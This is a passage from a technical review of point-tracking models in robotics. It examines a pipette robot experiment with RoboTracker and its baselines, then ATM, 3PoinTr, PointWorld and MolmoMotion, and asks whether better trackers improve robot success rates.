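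SAM3 can find a vial anywhere in the picture, but it sometimes identified the wrong object. It failed three times with a clear view, always at the second vial, and Shao and colleagues attribute these failures to duplicates or similar objects. Because SAM3 detects the vial anew each time, the program had no record of which vial it had been approaching.

When something covered part of the ring, SAM3 either missed the ring or returned a mask with a different shape. If a sheet of paper covered half of a ring 20 mm across, the centre of the visible half would be about 6 mm from the ring's true centre, so the arm would stop about 6 mm off. Further corrections wouldn't help, because each new mask would show the same half. A rigid fit avoids this error because it compares individual points, and the points on the visible half are enough to locate the whole ring.

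RoboTracker handled partly covered objects well. In one trial, a sheet of paper hid part of the ring around the first vial. The model labelled the points under the paper as hidden but still estimated their positions, and the robot completed both vial steps.

The system failed when an occlusion lasted too long or covered the whole target. In the failure Shao and colleagues show, the robot drew liquid from the first vial, but paper completely covered the second when the robot first looked for it. RoboTracker labelled every point as hidden. After someone removed the paper, the points stayed on the table beside the pipette tip instead of returning to the vial, and the pipette missed.

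Running SAM3 again might have saved that trial, since the vial was back in view. Whenever RoboTracker labels every point as hidden, the program could run SAM3 until it detects the vial again, then restart the tracker. It would still need a way to tell the two vials apart, perhaps differently coloured rings.

### Was it the training data?

Shao and colleagues present the experiment as an application of a tracker trained on RoboTrack-15M. But they didn't try any other point tracker, so the results can't show whether the robot data made a difference. The obvious comparison is AllTracker, which they fine-tuned to make RoboTracker. It scores only 0.8 AJ lower than RoboTracker on RoboTrack-Bench, both overall and on the YAM clips.

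AllTracker might well have performed similarly. The live version of TAPIR steered RoboTAP's arm to within several millimetres, and it scores 59.1 AJ on the RoboTAP videos, compared with 68.5 for AllTracker. But the pipette task depends on estimating where hidden points are, and we can't tell from the benchmarks which model is better at that.

The comparison with RAFT and SAM3 is better evidence for tracking in general, though it favours RoboTracker in some ways. RoboTracker had recent video, while the others had only the live image and what they needed from the demonstration. The occlusions also began partway through the task, after SAM3 had located the vials for RoboTracker. If paper had covered a vial from the start, RoboTracker would have had no points to follow.

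RAFT and SAM3 could also have used earlier frames. Teed and Deng tested a "warm start" for RAFT, which uses the flow from the previous pair of frames as the first guess for the next pair. This could help with vials that have moved far. SAM3's video tracker could have told the two vials apart, and Carion and colleagues report that it runs at close to real-time speed with about five objects. It probably wouldn't have helped with half-covered rings, because the centre of the visible part still wouldn't be the centre of the ring. The team could also have used SEA-RAFT, the newer flow model that helped their annotators label RoboTrack-Bench.

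RoboTracker also differs from RAFT in starting from a SAM3 detection, using more frames and being trained to estimate where hidden points are. Running RoboTracker with only the reference frame and the live frame would show how much of its lead comes from the video.

Testing the training data on the robot would take many more trials. To detect a difference between success rates of 85% and 75%, the team would need about 250 trials per tracker (calculated here for a 5% significance level and 80% power). The team could instead run AllTracker and RoboTracker on the same recorded camera videos and compare their estimated shifts with the vials' measured positions. This would take less work and reveal differences of a millimetre or two that a count of successes and failures can miss.

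## Other robot systems built on point tracks

The pipette robot runs its tracker while it works, but many other robot systems use a tracker only beforehand, to label the videos that a model learns from. A more accurate tracker could help those systems only by improving the training data.

### Learning from videos without robot commands

A policy is a program that turns camera images into robot movements. Researchers usually train one on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot, which take a long time to record. Ordinary video is easier to collect, but it doesn't contain the commands the policy has to learn.

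*Any-point Trajectory Modeling for Policy Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used point tracks to get round this. Its method, ATM, has two stages. First, CoTracker (the predecessor of CoTracker3) follows points through videos of the task, and the team discards the points that hardly move. A network then learns from the remaining tracks to predict where points will go over the next 16 steps, given their positions, an image and a written instruction.

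In the second stage, a policy learns from a few demonstrations which arm movements produce the predicted motion. It receives the current images and the predicted tracks of 32 points on a fixed grid. The network predicts new tracks at every step, so the robot can react to changes. No tracker runs at this stage because the network needs only the points' starting positions, which the grid provides.

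Wen and colleagues tested ATM mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with written instructions. Given ten demonstrations and 50 videos without robot commands for each task, ATM succeeded 63% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the best earlier method. That is an improvement of about 70%, although they report it as over 80%. On five tasks with a real arm, ATM averaged 93%, while a policy trained on the demonstrations alone averaged 58%.

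Training on videos of people also helped ATM. With ten robot demonstrations and no human video, it never folded a cloth successfully, but it succeeded 63% of the time after the team added videos of a person doing the tasks. The two-stage recipe is still in use, and *Learning Multi-Modal Trajectory Policies for Data-Efficient Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes it as the typical framework for policies guided by tracks.

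### Letting people do the task their own way

ATM also tracks points on the person or robot doing the task, so a video of a person teaches the network hand movements that a gripper often can't copy. *3PoinTr* (Hung, Duisterhof and Ichnowski, 2026) gives the example of standing a fallen glass upright. People grip the stem, but a robot arm that did the same would end up in a position from which it couldn't move freely. The robot instead puts its gripper inside the glass and lifts the rim. The glass has to end up standing with either method.

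3PoinTr learns only how the objects move. CoTracker3 follows a dense grid of points through each human video, and a depth model places the points in 3D. SAM3 finds the person's arm, and 3PoinTr treats every point on it as hidden. This should also correct some of the tracker's mistakes, such as labeling a point visible when the hand is in front of it.

A network learns from these tracks to predict how 2,048 points in the scene will move over the whole task. It makes this prediction once, before the robot starts. A second network compresses the predicted tracks into four short lists of numbers. The policy combines these lists with a live 3D view of the scene and the arm's current position, and outputs the next few movements.

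On four real tasks, with 20 robot demonstrations and 50 human videos per task, 3PoinTr succeeded in 75 of 80 trials. DP3, a policy that uses the same kind of 3D view but no tracks, succeeded in 55, and ATM in 16. ATM failed all 20 attempts to throw away a piece of paper. Hung and colleagues explain that the closed gripper hides nearly all of the paper, and ATM makes each new prediction from the current camera view. 3PoinTr, which made its prediction before the gripper closed, succeeded 18 times.

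In simulation, 3PoinTr led DP3 by 29.6 percentage points. The simulator supplied exact tracks, so the benefit of learning from tracks there didn't come from tracking errors. But the simulated and real tasks were different, so the two results can't be used to measure how much tracking errors hurt the real robot's performance.

### Predicting what a movement will do

ATM and 3PoinTr predict how a scene should change if the robot does its task well. The model in *PointWorld* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a particular movement, useful or not, so it can also learn from failed attempts.

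The training data covers about 500 hours, of which nearly 200 are real recordings from DROID and the rest are simulated. The team labels the DROID videos with CoTracker3, then uses depth and camera positions to convert the tracks to 3D. It computes the positions of points on the robot from the robot's joint angles.

PointWorld receives a 3D snapshot of the scene and the planned path of 300 to 500 points on the gripper. It predicts where every point in the scene will be at ten moments over the next second. To choose a movement, a person marks an object in the picture and sets a target position for it. The planner then works as follows:

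1. It generates 256 variations of a movement.
2. PointWorld predicts the result of each one over three seconds.
3. The planner gives each variation a cost J. The main part is the average squared distance between the object's predicted points and their targets, and there are smaller penalties for long or unreachable paths.
4. It averages the variations, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−J/β), with β = 0.05. A movement with a cost of 0.1 therefore counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a cost of 0.2.
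5. It repeats this 20 times, starting from the latest average.

The robot then carries out the movement without planning again. Since PointWorld needs only the snapshot, no tracker runs on the robot.

Huang and colleagues tried eight tasks on a real Franka arm, including pushing a book, folding a scarf and opening a microwave, with no demonstrations of any of them. They ran ten trials per task but did not test a competing method in these trials, so the results show that the approach can work, but not whether it works better than others.

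For points that move, the largest model's predictions had an average error of 31 mm, compared with 39 mm for the baseline, a graph network, which is an older kind of model for predicting physical interactions. In a laboratory whose recordings the team had left out of training, the error was about 30 mm, while a model trained on that laboratory's own data had an error of 29 mm.

CoTracker3 also labelled the real videos used for these tests. If it makes the same mistake in the training and test videos, a model that learns the mistake gets a better score. The team removed the least reliable fifth of the test points, but a filter trained on the same labels may miss a consistent error.

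### Forecasting motion from an instruction

MolmoMotion, which Ai2 released a few months before RoboTrack, is the closest of these systems to RoboTrack because AllTracker made its training tracks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran AllTracker on objects in 1.16 million videos, mostly of people handling things, and used estimated depth and camera motion to place the tracks in 3D. Given one or three frames, eight points on an object and an instruction, the model predicts the points' 3D positions over about the next two seconds.

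On HOT3D, a set of first-person videos of hands and objects, MolmoMotion's predictions were off by 10.9 cm on average. The best competing method, which works only for rigid objects with a known 3D shape, was off by 12.9 cm. On a second set of videos, MolmoMotion's error was 14.3 cm, compared with 16.7 cm for assuming that nothing moves. Each model had five attempts per clip, and only the best one counted.

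Zhang and colleagues used MolmoMotion's weights as the starting point for a policy that maps images and an instruction directly to arm movements, so the predicted tracks don't steer the robot. They trained a second policy the same way, on the same 20,000 simulated episodes, but started it from Molmo2, the vision-language model MolmoMotion is based on. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the first policy succeeded 76.3% of the time and the second 56.0%. Another policy did the grasping, so these figures cover only lifting, carrying and placing.

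The 20-point gain may not come entirely from the tracks. MolmoMotion had trained on a large amount of extra video, and no control model was trained on the same video with a different goal. The paper is also unclear about whether MolmoMotion had trained on clips from MolmoSpaces, the test simulator, before the robot stage. The main text suggests it had not, but an appendix lists about 185,000 MolmoSpaces clips among the sources of the original training set.

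Zhang and colleagues leave tests on a real robot to future work. The more accurate version of MolmoMotion takes 148 seconds to predict about two seconds of motion, which is far too slow to guide a robot directly. A faster version takes 1.1 seconds.

### Errors in the labels

Some of the mistakes a tracker makes when labelling training videos have little effect on the trained model. Suppose 50 videos show a cup moving 20 cm, but in five of them the tracked point slips onto the table and the tracker records no movement. A model that minimises absolute error, as 3PoinTr's track predictor does, learns the median, which is still 20 cm, while one that minimises squared error learns the average, 18 cm. But if a hand covers the cup at the same moment in most of the videos, the tracker may fail in most of them, which would make the median wrong too.

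Researchers can also filter the labels before training, because there is no hurry. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that points on a solid object stay the same distance apart. They pick 16 reliable tracks on each object and check how far every other point strays from its usual distance to them. If e is that discrepancy in one frame and s is the track's own median discrepancy, the frame gets a weight of

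w = exp(−e/s)

If a point on a mug is typically off by 2 mm and then jumps to being off by 10 mm, its weight falls from 0.37 to 0.007. The filter drops tracks with unusually low average weights and smooths the rest. It would probably miss all the points sliding onto the gripper together, because the distances between them might hardly change. On cloth, it can give low weights to accurate tracks, because the distances between points change even when the tracking is perfect.

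To limit the effect of bad labels during training, PointWorld estimates how uncertain each point is and gives less weight to errors on uncertain points. Huang and colleagues noticed that models trained only on real data often predicted that an object would stay still even when the gripper was touching it, and they attribute this to the precautions against noisy labels. Adding simulated data, which has exact labels, gave more balanced behaviour. Better real labels might have a similar effect, but the tracker is only one source of noise. The estimated camera positions were also typically off by 1.8 cm, which can make a gripper seem to touch an object that it misses.

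RoboTrack-Bench scores may exaggerate the tracking errors in PointWorld's data. Huang and colleagues cut the DROID recordings into clips of about one second, much shorter than the benchmark's. They start new tracks in each clip, so a point has little time to drift or to disappear and come back.

For MolmoMotion, Ai2 could replace AllTracker with RoboTracker without changing anything else, because the two trackers have the same design. But the benefit is doubtful, because most of MolmoMotion's videos show human hands, and RoboTracker did slightly worse than AllTracker on the human EgoVerse clips.

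### Errors on the arm

When a tracker runs live, as on the pipette robot, no later stage can remove its mistakes. The robot also can't wait for later frames to show where a hidden point went.

Point Policy is an example of the risk. It marks a few key points on the robot and the object, and Co-Tracker follows the object's points while the arm moves. These points are the policy's main information about the scene. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for transferring skills from people to robots, found that Point Policy did well on a variety of tasks but much worse on long pick-and-place tasks. It attributes the weaker results to Co-Tracker and to the step that finds the points in the first frame. When something covered the points, the tracks went wrong, and the policy kept using them. These errors affected the policy even though it had been trained on imperfect tracks.

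Tracking accuracy should therefore matter more for live use, and recovery after an occlusion probably matters most. A steady error of a millimetre or two may be harmless if the gripper is wide enough, but a point that jumps to another object can make the whole attempt fail.

### Does a better tracker mean more successful robots?

No published experiment seems to have compared the same robot system's success rates with a weaker and a stronger tracker. Ai2's pipette trials compare point tracking to optical flow and object masks, and each of the four systems above used only one tracker.

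*GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its policy focuses on a few points, such as the tip of a scoop and the edge of a box. The policy normally predicts these points itself, but a person can correct them by clicking on the first image, and Co-Tracker then follows the moving ones. In simulation, the team added errors to the tracked points to study how they affected the robot's success. Such errors only partly resemble those of a weaker tracker, because random noise scatters a point around the right place, while a real tracker that loses a point may follow the wrong object for the rest of the task.

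The same team's main experiment does show that having the right points matters. When objects were in unfamiliar places or the table had a distracting pattern, having a person correct the points raised the success rate by about 15 to 30 percentage points.

*AuRA* (2026) does swap trackers, but it aims to reconstruct objects in simulation from recordings of a robot handling them. MV-TAP, a tracker that uses several cameras, generally gave better reconstructions and predictions than MVTracker when both started from the same kind of points. A separate test compared two ways of locating the points where the robot acts on the object. All 26 reconstructions worked with positions calculated from the robot's joints, but only two worked with positions from MV-TAP. Tracking errors can evidently make a later step fail, though here that step was a reconstruction and not a robot's task.

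*Play2Perfect* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. Its policies assemble parts using estimates of an object's position and angle instead of point tracks. Training included random errors of 1 cm and 5 degrees in these estimates, and the policies coped with even larger errors in simulation. They failed in 18 of 60 real trials. It was easy to tell when the system had lost the object completely, but not whether smaller errors had contributed to the other failures.

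A fairly simple direct test would be to relabel Hung and colleagues' 200 human videos with a different tracker, retrain 3PoinTr and repeat the trials. The tasks would need to be harder, because the robot already succeeds in 75 of 80 trials and has little room to improve. It would also make sense to include a clearly worse tracker, such as TAPNext. If that didn't change the robot's success rate, a gain of one or two AJ points would be unlikely to help.

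### Policies without tracks

A policy that maps images directly to actions avoids these problems. It needs no tracker, and nobody has to decide which points matter. It can also learn to use helpful details in the image that no track would capture. But it usually needs more demonstrations.

Hung and colleagues' simulations include such a policy, Diffusion Policy, which uses colour images and the arm's position. The table shows success averaged over four tasks.

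| Policy | Input | 20 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Images | 23% | 36% | 69% |
| ATM | Images and predicted 2D tracks | 29% | 54% | 63% |
| DP3 | 3D point clouds | 35% | 48% | 65% |
| 3PoinTr | 3D point clouds and predicted 3D tracks | 65% | 83% | 93% |

Diffusion Policy trailed ATM with 20 or 50 demonstrations per task and overtook it with 100. This fits the idea that tracks mainly make up for a shortage of demonstrations, but Diffusion Policy's lead at 100 depends on one task, standing the glass upright, where it succeeded 76.5% of the time and ATM 32.5%. ATM was still ahead on average across the other three tasks.

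3PoinTr is far ahead of both at every size, so the results don't show that tracks stop being useful. Some of its lead over Diffusion Policy comes from 3D input. When Hung and colleagues gave 3PoinTr 2D tracks and Diffusion Policy's image network instead, its average with 20 demonstrations fell from 65% to 36%, still 12 points above Diffusion Policy. None of these tests uses more than 100 demonstrations per task, and large robotics projects have far more data.

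Murooka and colleagues tested a policy that uses explicit points. Without corrections, its standard version beat Diffusion Policy by about 15 percentage points under familiar conditions, but did slightly worse than Diffusion Policy when the table had a distracting pattern. A policy that relies on a few points can do worse than one that uses the whole image if it picks the wrong points.

MolmoMotion combines the two approaches. Its policy learns about motion from tracks during training and then works directly from images. If this also succeeds on real robots, developers could benefit from better trackers without running one on the robot.
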